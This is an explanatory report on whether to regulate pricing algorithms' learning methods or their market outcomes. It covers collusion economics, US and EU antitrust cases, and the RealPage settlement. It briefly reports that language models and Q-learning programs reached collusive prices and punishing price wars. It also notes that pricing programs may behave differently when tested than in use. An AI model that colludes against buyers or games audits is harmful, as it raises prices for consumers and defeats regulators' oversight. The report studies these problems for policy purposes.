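# Regulating Learning Methods or Regulating Outcomes in Algorithmic Markets

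## What pricing algorithms do and what the two kinds of rule would control

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a seller's prices from data. Airlines have used such software for decades, and online shops, petrol stations, hotels and landlords now use it too. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note prepared for a summit of competition authorities, lists prices, sales volumes, stock levels and how strongly customers react to price changes as possible inputs. The software forecasts demand, estimates how different prices would affect revenue, profit or market share, and produces a price. Sometimes the price goes live within seconds, but more often a person sees it first. Surveys in the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) suggest that a substantial minority of firms track rivals' prices with software, and that only a small proportion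 of those firms let it update their own prices automatically.

Software that predicts demand works in two stages. In training, a developer fits a model to data, and at runtime, the fitted model produces prices. The US Justice Department (2025) made this distinction in its proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In that document, training covers any analysis of data that creates or adjusts a model, and runtime covers a landlord's use of the software to get prices for particular units. Distinguishing the stages lets a regulator limit the data used in one and treat the other differently.

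Competition authorities worry that sellers who let software set their prices may charge more than they would in a competitive market, even without agreeing to. Some scholars and officials would restrict the software, others would regulate the prices, and still others think existing law is enough.

### A market with two sellers

A simple example shows what "more than competition would allow" means. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. A unit costs 0.1 for seller 1 to make and 0.2 for seller 2. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each wants a single unit. A buyer's values for the two products, v₁ and v₂, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, and buys nothing if each product's price exceeds its value.

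Seller 1 therefore makes a sale with probability Pr[v₁ − p₁ ≥ max(v₂ − p₂, 0)], where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. When seller 1 charges less than seller 2, this probability equals (1 − p₂²)/2 + p₂ − p₁. Seller 1's average profit per arriving buyer is that probability times (p₁ − 0.1).

The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round of competition. It is about 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2. Both prices are far above cost even without collusion, because some buyers prefer one product, so each seller can charge more than cost without losing all its buyers. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. If the two sellers acted together to maximise their combined profit, they would charge about 0.60 and 0.66.

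| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.114 | 73% |
| Collusive | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 60% |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.177 | 0.108 | 66% |

The sellers' combined gain looks modest, at about 0.018 per arriving buyer. Buyers lose about 0.070, roughly four times as much, partly because those who still buy pay more and partly because about one in eight arriving buyers now leaves without buying.

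The last row of the table shows why collusion is hard. With seller 2 at 0.66, seller 1's chance of a sale is 0.942 − p₁, so its profit is (p₁ − 0.1)(0.942 − p₁), which peaks halfway between 0.1 and 0.942, at about 0.52. Seller 1 therefore earns more by undercutting than by keeping its price at 0.60. Seller 2 also gains by undercutting, since its best price when seller 1 charges 0.60 is 0.56, for a profit of 0.130. Once either seller cuts its price, the high prices collapse quickly. Seller 2's best response to 0.52 is about 0.55, and seller 1's best response to 0.55 is about 0.50, which returns the market to competitive prices. Prices of 0.60 and 0.66 will therefore last only if something keeps the sellers from undercutting.

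### What holds a high price up

Cartels keep prices high by threatening to punish firms that undercut. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes the simplest version. Each firm starts at the high price and stays there as long as every rival does. If one firm prices below it, the others drop to the competitive price. Economists call this reward-and-punishment pricing. The punishment need not last forever. In the two-seller market, a single round at competitive prices costs seller 1 nearly twice what it gained by undercutting. Seller 2 gains more from undercutting and loses less in a price war, so deterring it takes two rounds.

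Harrington defines collusion by this scheme, in which the price a firm charges today affects what its rivals will charge tomorrow, and not by the price level. A government price floor could produce supracompetitive prices without collusion, and a firm could set a foolishly high price on its own.

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep prices above competitive levels by reacting to one another, without an agreement. The US Supreme Court described it in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful", because antitrust liability for collusion depends on an agreement.

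### Three ways to leave the price to software

The oldest and most common pricing programs follow fixed rules that the seller picks from a menu, such as "match the lowest rival" or "go one cent under". Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) note in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that these tools remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn.

A fixed rule can be enough to raise prices. Suppose seller 2's software copies seller 1's price the moment it changes. If seller 1 cuts its price, it now gains only customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and none from seller 2. Seller 1's best price rises from 0.50 to about 0.61, and seller 2 matches it. Nearly all the extra profit goes to seller 2. On Harrington's definition this is not quite collusion, since only one of the two sellers runs a rule that reacts, but buyers face 0.61 from both. Hillenbrand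 and colleagues found something similar when people built pricing rules on a mock dashboard and the rules then competed for 50 periods. Average prices were highest where the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which responds to a rival's move in kind. When language models filled in the dashboard instead, the ones built for step-by-step reasoning reached higher prices than the human sellers had.

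Many sellers buy their prices from a vendor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes how such products typically work, based on the developers' promotional material. The software trains on past prices, sales and costs, uses live data to set new prices, then adds the resulting sales to its data and repeats the process. Problems may arise when competitors use the same vendor. The OECD's 2025 note, drawing on a joint study by the French and German authorities, distinguishes alignment in code, where rivals run the same or a similar program, from alignment in data, where the program draws on a pool of rivals' information. In the two-seller market, a vendor that held both firms' costs and sales records could compute 0.60 and 0.66 directly and recommend them. It could also use the same records to optimise for each client separately, which the OECD does not regard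 as necessarily restricting competition.

Self-learning programs are given a goal, usually profit, and learn by trial and error how to reach it. Harrington imagines two booksellers whose managers each adopt such a program without knowing that the other has. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then prices and profits rise. Both managers are delighted and keep the software, though neither can explain what it does. Harrington assumed this could happen in order to ask what the law should do about it. By 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, could cite simulations of programs using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. These programs responded to a forced price cut with a temporary price war, then returned to the earlier high prices. When programs keep learning while they sell, training and runtime overlap, so a rule for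 one stage is hard to separate from a rule for the other.

### What each kind of rule would examine

A regulator who wants buyers to pay 0.50 rather than 0.60 has to decide whether to examine sellers' communications, their pricing rules, or their prices. Calvano and colleagues compare what is visible when people collude and when software does. People talk to one another, which leaves evidence, but their pricing rules stay in their heads. Software may reach a high price without communicating, but its pricing rule is in the program, where an auditor can test it. The price is visible in both cases but hard to judge.

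A method rule limits how firms may build, train or feed data to a pricing algorithm, whatever prices result. For example, the RealPage settlement, as the Justice Department announced it, bars the software from using competitors' nonpublic data at runtime and requires any nonpublic data used in training to be at least 12 months old. If the two sellers shared a vendor under such terms, an inspector would check whether the software had used seller 2's private sales figures to set seller 1's price. The inspector would not need to know that the competitive price is 0.50. The vendor would satisfy the rule by obeying these limits, even if its clients kept charging 0.60.

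An outcome rule acts on observed prices, margins or pricing conduct, whatever software produced them. The OECD's 2023 note mentions such regulation, which would bring prices back down if they rose to potentially collusive levels after firms adopted pricing software. The inspector can ignore the program but must know the competitive price, which depends on costs. Someone who sees only prices of 0.60 and 0.66 cannot rule out that the sellers' costs are about 0.26 and 0.38, which would make those prices exactly competitive. Hartline and colleagues partly avoid this problem by examining conduct. Their audit measures swap regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another. Seller 1 has some swap regret because it charged 0.60 when 0.52 would have earned more.

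Some proposals are hard to classify as method rules or outcome rules. Calvano and colleagues want authorities to test algorithms in controlled conditions and prohibit those that respond to a price cut with a punishing price war. This would be a method rule, because a firm would break it by running the software, even in a week when its prices were low. A regulator who looked for the same retaliation in a market's price history would be applying an outcome rule.

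### Where the positions part

Supporters of current law can point out that in 2023 the OECD knew of no enforcement case in which software had colluded tacitly on its own. The lack of cases may mean the problem is small, or equally that authorities have had no reason to bring one because their law requires an agreement.

Those who want a new rule disagree about where the high prices come from. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over the simulations, in which some economists attribute the high prices to coordination and others to programs trying too few prices to find a profitable price cut. If poor exploration is the cause, better training might fix it without regulating prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that the results depend strongly on what information the programs use to set prices, which lends some support to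 limits on data. But if a simple matching rule can take the two sellers to 0.61, a regulation covering only learning programs would miss it.

Both kinds of rule have to work against firms that would rather not comply. Reading source code may reveal little, because a program that has learned to sustain high prices contains no trace of an intent to collude, as Hartline (2026) observes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A program may also behave differently when tested, and Hartline and colleagues bring up the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran clean in tests and dirty on the road. A test of prices gives sellers a reason to behave as though their costs were 0.26 and 0.38. The choice between the rules depends heavily on how often firms would succeed in such evasion, and on what skills and records an authority would need to catch them.

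*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that learning programs pick up information from one another simply by trading in the same market, and that banning every such exchange could shut out programs that would have found the competitive price. In the United States, a rule must also survive any court challenge. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported that a federal ruling had blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting software.

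## The case for keeping antitrust law's test of agreement

The simplest response to pricing software is to write no new rule. Supporters of this approach accept that buyers sometimes overpay. They argue that antitrust law already punishes rivals who agree on prices, with or without software, and that it permits other high prices for good reasons.

### What the law asks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits any "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read those words as requiring an agreement, which judges have described as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which rivals cooperate without settling on a plan. EU judges still look for direct or indirect contact between the firms. In a 1975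 case about sugar producers, the EU's Court of Justice said that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and to what it expects them to do. Tacit collusion on its own therefore breaks neither law.

A plaintiff who proves an agreement under Section 1 must also show that it restrains trade unreasonably. For most agreements, a court applies the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. Price fixing between competitors falls under the per se rule instead, so the court condemns it without asking what it did to prices, because such agreements almost always raise them and cut output. If the managers of the two sellers in the earlier example agreed to charge 0.60 and 0.66, they would break the law even if they could show that the prices were fair. They would break no law if they reached the same prices by watching each other,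 though buyers would lose just as much.

Conspirators rarely write their agreements down, so courts accept indirect evidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, set out the usual test. Plaintiffs must show that the firms behaved alike and that "plus factors" point to an agreement, such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. When a market has only a few sellers, motive and conduct against self-interest may prove little, because a seller that expects rivals to match a price cut has its own reason not to make one.

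### Turner, Posner and the problem of a remedy

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this line in 1962. He argued that a seller who keeps its price high because rivals would match any cut is acting as rationally as a seller in a crowded market who accepts the going price. If courts called this an agreement, they would have no sensible remedy to order. Telling sellers to disregard their rivals would require them to act irrationally, and telling them to lower their prices would turn judges into price regulators. Turner thought that if the problem was too few firms, the better remedy was to break them up.

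Richard Posner argued in 1969 that high prices do not follow automatically from having few sellers, because a seller that cuts its price can usually win customers before rivals notice and match the cut. In his view, sellers who all pass up that gain are cooperating. One makes an offer by raising its price, and the others accept by raising theirs. Posner thought that Section 1 could cover such conduct and that fines and damages would deter it, as they deter cartels.

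The courts mostly sided with Turner. In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (Breyer, 1988), a group of manufacturers had published identical price lists for pipe couplings. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, found no agreement because each firm had its own reason to copy the industry leader. Without defending the resulting prices, he wrote that courts tolerate them because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A judge cannot easily order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions when setting prices.

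In the two-seller market, such an order would at least have a clear meaning. Each seller would treat the other's price as fixed, and prices would fall back to the competitive level. But to check compliance, a judge would need to know the sellers' costs and how buyers value each product. Breyer's case shows how hard that is. One manufacturer's price list gave a return of .67 on couplings with an average unit cost of .78, and Breyer did not see how a jury could tell what the figures meant.

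The Supreme Court gave another reason for restraint in its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, which described tacit collusion as lawful. Liggett, a cigarette maker later renamed Brooke Group, accused a rival of selling generic cigarettes below cost to force Liggett's prices up. Liggett claimed the rival would recover its losses once the industry had tacitly returned to high prices. The Court thought that recovery too unlikely on the evidence. Firms that cannot talk must coordinate through market signals, which it called "a blunt and imprecise means of ensuring smooth cooperation".

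Posner himself came to accept the test of agreement. As an appeals judge, he ruled in *Aircraft Check Services v. Verizon Wireless* (Posner, 2015) for four phone companies that handled 90% of US text messages. Between 2005 and 2008 their price for a single message had risen to 20 cents, from as little as 2, while costs fell. After three years of collecting documents, the plaintiffs' best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise "colusive". Posner wrote that "express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not", and added, in answer to the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, that this was probably how the law should be. A seller has to charge some price, and if matching the prevailing one were illegal, the safe course might be to charge cost plus a reasonable return and be ready to prove it. Governments used to regulate public utilities this way. A newcomer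 would also break the law by charging the prevailing price, so the rule might discourage entry in the markets that need it.

However, Breyer's opinion notes a limit to the remedy problem. Some industries used "basing-point" pricing, in which every seller quoted freight charges from the same city, wherever its factory was. This helped keep prices high by making secret discounts easier to spot. US agencies banned the practice even where firms had come to use it without an agreement, because they believed they could write a workable order. Even if courts cannot ban high prices, they may be able to ban a particular practice that helps keep them high, which is what many method rules attempt.

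### Hotels that share a pricing program

Two recent cases apply the agreement requirement to software, and both involve Cendyn, which sells programs under the Rainmaker name that recommend room rates to hotels. Guests sued Cendyn and its clients in Las Vegas and in Atlantic City.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Nevada, ruled against the Las Vegas guests. On appeal, the guests had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software, leaving only the argument that many separate licences, taken together, had raised room rates. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels might hire. Each hotel would learn the same things about customers and might raise its prices as a result, but would still want to win guests from the others. The licences did not limit any hotel's freedom to compete,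 so the court saw no need to apply the rule of reason. The plaintiffs' allegation that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations did not change the result.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) objected to requiring plaintiffs to link the licences to a restraint on competition between hotels. But the guests also never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to set another's prices, and the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if they had. The court also left open whether a firm that hands binding control of its prices to an outsider restrains trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

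In Atlantic City the guests kept their claim of an agreement. They alleged that Cendyn ran each casino-hotel's current prices and occupancy through the program "along with" its competitors', that hotels needed special permission to override the results, and that Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode them. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by 22%, which was odd for businesses that had long sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers. A Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

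A trial judge dismissed the complaint for lack of an agreement among the hotels, and the Third Circuit reversed in July 2026. The judges reasoned that raising rates as rooms emptied made sense only if each hotel expected the others not to undercut it. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested imagining a man named Bob in place of the algorithm. If Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, a program probably may not either. The judges distinguished this arrangement from petrol stations that happen to use the same spreadsheet formulas. They did not decide how Cendyn's software works, and the guests must still prove their allegations.

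Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past a motion to dismiss before the Third Circuit's ruling. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the ruling lowers the bar for plaintiffs, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible route to the Supreme Court. The two courts conflict less than they seem to, because the complaint before the Third Circuit alleged both an agreement and pooled data, while the complaint before the other court no longer claimed an agreement and did not allege pooled data.

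Judges also disagree about which standard fits shared software. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee applied the rule of reason to renters' claims against RealPage and its landlord clients. A year later a judge in Seattle applied the per se rule to similar claims about Yardi, a competing vendor. The choice matters to defendants because the rule of reason lets them argue that their software benefits tenants.

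### Doubts about collusion outside simulations

Defenders of current law see these cases as evidence that it works. Gardner and Londoño (2026), in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that the Las Vegas ruling protects ordinary use of a shared tool, while the RealPage settlement shows that enforcers can already stop the misuse of private data. They incorrectly write that the Rainmaker tool collects no proprietary data; the Las Vegas guests alleged that hotels continuously fed it non-public prices and occupancy. They also concede that a settlement binds only its parties and that a later administration may take a different view. They prefer to rely on easier entry, for instance through looser zoning, so that new landlords can undercut expensive ones.

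In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Terziev and Gulker (2026) say that the effect of rent-setting software depends on its data and goals. They worry that a patchwork of vague laws leaves vendors and landlords unsure what is legal.

Gardner and Londoño point out that the simulations in which programs reach high prices independently assume few sellers and no new ones. Collusion weakened most when the experimenters let competitors enter at random. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker raised a more basic doubt in 2019, finding that better demand forecasts increase the temptation to undercut when buyers are willing to pay high prices. Similarly, in the two-seller market, seller 1 gains 0.006 per buyer by undercutting on an ordinary day and loses 0.011 in one round of price war, so it keeps its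 price high. If its software predicts three times the usual number of buyers tomorrow, undercutting that day gains 0.018, more than it would lose in one round of ordinary-day price war. A longer price war would still deter it, so the forecast makes collusion harder but not impossible.

Forecasts can also help a cartel. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) describes work by Jason O'Connor and Nathan Wilson on sellers who cannot tell whether they lost sales to weak demand or to a rival's secret discount. Better data lets sellers tell the difference and so sustain collusion that would otherwise collapse. It also shows them when cheating would be most profitable, so the overall effect on buyers is ambiguous. Nazzini and Henderson complain of "woefully little empirical research" on how pricing algorithms behave in real markets. Both sides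 should therefore be cautious, because the lack of proven cases means little if few people have looked.

### When there is no conversation to find

The agreement test worked in Atlantic City because the guests could point to a vendor, pooled data and an executive's remarks. If each hotel had instead trained its own program on its own records and its rivals' public prices, and the programs had learned not to undercut one another, the guests would have had only parallel prices, a motive and a failure to compete. Courts usually regard these as normal among a few sellers who watch one another. Harrington's two booksellers, who adopted learning programs without knowing about each other, could truthfully deny that they had ever communicated, even though their customers paid the higher price. Nazzini and Henderson note that whether US or EU law could reach such a case is still debated.

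Software also undermines the assumption that tacit collusion is rare because market signals are crude. The Third Circuit thought that algorithms could overcome the crudeness of these signals, and people have already done so using only prices. In 2013 the regulator of Alberta's wholesale electricity market warned that suppliers were marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. A machine-learning program could identify the bidder with 86% accuracy. After the warning, the obvious patterns in the prices' decimals disappeared, but within three months the program's accuracy had recovered to 82%.

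Posner's 1969 argument relied on the delay before rivals matched a price cut, and software that responds within seconds nearly removes that delay. Turner's description of sellers who gain nothing by cutting prices therefore fits more markets than it did in 1962, and the harm to buyers that he was willing to leave to other remedies is also more widespread.

Defenders of the agreement test can still ask, as Breyer did, what a court should order. Software makes that question easier to answer, because a judge cannot make a manager ignore rivals but can order a firm to stop running a program whose responses an auditor has tested. But the replacement program will respond to rivals too. Matching a competitor's price cut spreads competition through a market, but cartels also use it to punish a firm that cheated. Any rule that goes beyond agreement therefore has to specify which responses to rivals'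 prices sellers may still make.

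## The case for restricting shared data and shared pricing software

American enforcers have found a way to write such a rule without deciding how a seller may respond to a rival's price, which is to regulate the vendor that the rivals share. A vendor is a convenient target because it is one firm with contracts, records and code, and a court can limit the licences under which it receives data. Rental housing has been the main test. The Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company that is the largest provider of pricing software for US apartment buildings, in August 2024. It added six apartment managers to the case in January 2025 and settled with RealPage that November.

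### How pooled records could raise rents

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, the landlord, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, sent RealPage details of its leasing business every day, including how many tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what rent. Competing landlords did the same. The records came from the programs that landlords already used to collect rent and track maintenance.

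RealPage trained three models on private data of this kind, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit in a particular building. The other two predict whether a tenant whose lease is ending will renew, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one after. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at a landlord's building, then recommends a rent. The leases the landlord then signs go back into the pool and help set its rivals' recommendations.

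Suppose one landlord's applicants start accepting $1,650 for a one-bedroom apartment that rented for $1,600 last month. A neighbouring landlord would normally see only the advertised rent, and would have to risk vacancies to find out whether its own applicants would pay more. With pooled records, the pricing software can recommend a higher rent before the neighbouring landlord has tried it on anyone. The Justice Department argues that landlords without this information compete harder for tenants.

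In principle, pooled data could lower rents as easily as raise them. The department alleged that RealPage had designed the product to favour increases. The software used competitors' data to calculate a minimum and a maximum market rent for each type of apartment. It would not recommend less than the minimum, but it could recommend more than the maximum. If rivals' one-bedrooms ran from $1,500 to $1,900, a landlord whose vacancies justified $1,425 would get a recommendation of $1,500, while a landlord whose full building justified $1,980 would get $1,980. Landlords also met in RealPage's user groups, where the department alleged they discussed pricing strategies and market trends. RealPage settled without admitting any of these allegations.

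### When a shared vendor harms competition

*A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) describes three ways a shared vendor can do harm. Its clients may agree to fix prices and use the vendor as a go-between. They may agree only to exchange information, which is how the Justice Department framed its case against RealPage. Or the vendor may build higher prices into its software without its clients' knowledge.

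Lawyers call the first arrangement a hub-and-spoke cartel. The hub is usually a manufacturer that persuades competing shops to stick to its suggested retail price. Harrington thinks a pricing vendor would be a much more effective hub. It can adjust the collusive price as demand changes, it receives each client's actual prices and so notices cheating almost at once, and it can punish a cheat by withdrawing the software.

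Such a cartel is stronger when the vendor's software is useful. A firm that refuses the software can undercut the firms that use it, but it gives up good forecasts. The better the forecasts, the more the cartel can raise prices before firms gain by refusing the software. An authority therefore can't treat the software's benefits to its clients as a sign that they are innocent.

Harrington also thinks this kind of cartel is harder to prove. A court has reason to be suspicious when a manufacturer takes a close interest in shops' prices, but discussing prices is what a pricing vendor's clients pay for. Plaintiffs often argue that no firm would give a vendor its confidential data unless it knew its rivals were doing the same. Harrington disagrees, because a firm could gain from the vendor's skill even if no competitor signed up. The Atlantic City hotel guests made more progress by pointing out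 that, unusually, room rates rose while occupancy fell.

#### A vendor acting on its own

A vendor that is not conspiring with anyone might still want high prices, since its clients compete with one another. Harrington and Ortner (2025) test this possibility with a model in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*. In the model, the vendor knows how strong demand is in each part of a market, but its clients do not. It designs one pricing rule to maximise its income from licence fees. Harrington discloses that a defendant in related litigation had retained him.

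Some illustrative numbers show how the model works. Many similar landlords each rent apartments in two neighbourhoods, one of them busy and one quiet. Each apartment costs $400 a month to run. A landlord's number of tenants in a neighbourhood is

a − 0.1 × (its own rent) + 0.05 × (its rivals' average rent),

where a is 230 in the busy neighbourhood and 170 in the quiet one. A landlord that raises its rent by $10 thus loses one tenant, and it gains one when its rivals raise theirs by $20. In the simplest version of the model, a landlord that takes the software always follows it.

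| | Busy neighbourhood | Quiet neighbourhood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords cannot tell which is busy | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Each landlord has its own forecasting software | $1,800 | $1,400 | $1,600 |
| One vendor supplies everyone and maximises its fees | $1,900 | $1,300 | $1,600 |
| One vendor supplies everyone and maximises landlords' joint profit | about $2,180 | about $1,580 | about $1,880 |

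A vendor that maximizes its fees does not change the average rent. The most it can charge a landlord is the difference between that landlord's profit with the software and its profit without it. If the software raised rents, a landlord that refused it would gain even more than those that used it, because it could undercut them, so the vendor would have to lower its fee.

The vendor does make rents respond more strongly to demand. Here b is the number of tenants a landlord loses when it raises its rent by a dollar, and d is the number it gains when its rivals raise theirs by a dollar. With separate software, each extra prospective tenant adds 1/(2b − d) dollars to the rent, or $6.67 in this example. With a common vendor, each adds 1/(2b − 2d) dollars, or $10. The vendor raises rents further because each landlord in the busy neighbourhood loses fewer tenants when all rents there rise together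 than when it raises its rent alone.

Compared with separate software, tenants in the busy neighbourhood lose about $13,750 a month per landlord, and tenants in the quiet one gain about $10,250. The losses are larger than the gains because the busy neighbourhood has more tenants. Landlords earn an extra $1,000 each before paying the vendor. An earlier model, in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, also had lower consumer welfare and higher industry profit, with larger effects when buyers switch easily between sellers.

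In the last row, the landlords collude through a vendor that charges them nothing. They can add about $280 to the average rent before one of them would do better by refusing the software and undercutting the rest at about $1,670 in both neighbourhoods. If demand in the two neighbourhoods differed by twice as much, they could add about $570.

This difference gives courts a possible test. If the vendor is acting alone, its clients' average price should stay the same however many firms subscribe. *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, in Economic Policy, explains that if the clients have an agreement, their average price should rise with the share of firms that subscribe, and subscribers should charge more than non-subscribers. Plaintiffs could sometimes check whether the average price rises with the share of subscribers using only public prices, before they have seen any of the vendor's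 documents. The evidence on rents is mixed so far. Harrington and Ortner cite a study of US apartments that found signs of both better pricing and weaker competition.

#### Would a ban on shared data help?

In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington (2025) finds existing competition law inadequate for shared pricing software. He also finds that some recently proposed remedies, including bans, neglect the benefits vendors offer and may not prevent the harm.

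In the example, the vendor needs to know which neighbourhood is busy to recommend $1,900 and $1,300. If advertised rents and vacancies reveal this, a ban on private data would change nothing. If the vendor could learn it only from landlords' private records, the ban would return all rents to $1,600. Tenants as a whole would be better off, but the vendor's forecasts would be lost, along with any benefit they brought outside this simple model.

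Restricting data has better support when demand varies from seller to seller. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, compares a market where software may respond to each rival's private changes in demand with one where it may not. Sharing this information makes prices more sensitive to those changes and makes sellers' prices move together more closely. Both effects are stronger when one vendor designs the software for everyone than when sellers design their own. On this evidence, limiting the use of rivals' data does the most good in markets with a shared vendor, which is where enforcers have applied such limits.

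### What the RealPage judgment requires

In the law review note *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, Chen (2026) argues that scholars have focused too much on whether software colludes as people do. She would have regulators look at how pricing systems are built, including the data they use and the third parties that supply them. The RealPage judgment comes close to this approach, although it settled a case about unlawful agreements.

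The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) centers on a ban on using rivals' private data at runtime, with two exceptions. First, a building with less than two years of its own records may use data from another owner's building if its own owner has nothing comparable. The other building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not supply the same data to competing owners in one area. Second, RealPage may keep using market surveys, in which staff phoned or emailed landlords for private figures, if it collected them before 30 September 2024, but it may not run new ones.

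The limits on training data are looser: RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data once the data are 12 months old, unless they come from a lease still in force. The Justice Department chose these limits because most US leases last 12 months and only about 7% last longer. The limits on rents are stricter than those on other private data. Only the model that predicts how tenants will respond to an approved renewal offer may train on other owners' rents, because it cannot work without them, and RealPage may not use those rents to calculate a market rent.

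The judgment also bars RealPage's three current models from detecting any effect narrower than a state, and limits any future model trained on private data to national effects. The department reasoned that statewide patterns were unlikely to help landlords coordinate because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. In the example, a model trained under these limits could learn how tenants generally react to a rent increase, but could not learn from rivals' old leases which neighbourhood is busy.

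Other terms address the features that favoured rent increases. If RealPage's software limits how far a recommendation can move in a day, the limit must be the same in both directions, and the landlord must choose the percentage. If a landlord allows recommendations above the market range, the software must also let it allow them below the range by the same percentage. With a range of $1,500 to $1,900, a landlord that allows recommendations up to 5% above the range ($1,995) must be able to allow them down to 5% below it ($1,425). RealPage may no longer build the range from competitors' private data.

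Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting or discourage them from overriding. In a version of Harrington and Ortner's model in which clients can ignore the software, a landlord would earn more by charging $1,825 when everyone else charges $1,900 in the busy neighbourhood, and $1,375 when everyone else charges $1,300 in the quiet one. The vendor deters landlords from departing from its recommendations by threatening to cut them off. A ban on punishing overrides removes that threat, whatever data the vendor uses. The ban is less useful against landlords who accept the recommendations out of habit.

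A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the department may extend this by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees and collect documents, and the department can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department may end it after four. The department considered a full trial, where it could have sought similar limits, but preferred to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty.

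These terms would not transfer easily to other markets, and the department says that limits on private data need an industry-specific analysis. A 12-month delay suits a business with 12-month leases. Hotels change their rates daily, so a much shorter delay might make their data useless for coordination, and a year's delay might deprive them of useful forecasts without any added benefit.

### Approval, and the claims that remain

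The court has given the RealPage settlement final approval. By July 2026 the Justice Department was referring to the judgment as entered, so the seven years should run until 2033. Reports in May differed on whether the approval was final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), published on 18 May, called it final in the headline and preliminary in the summary. The next day, Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported that a federal judge in North Carolina had signed off on the settlement.

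MLex also wrongly reported that the states were part of the deal. Nine states that sued alongside the Justice Department have settled separately with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. *AG Campbell secures $7 million multistate settlement with property management company LivCor*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in June 2026, listed RealPage, Camden, Pinnacle and Willow Bridge as remaining defendants. RealPage has since argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

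Renters brought their own case in Tennessee, and RealPage and other defendants settled it while denying wrongdoing. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. A court had approved the settlement by early November 2026, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Koenig (2026) reported in July, in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages.

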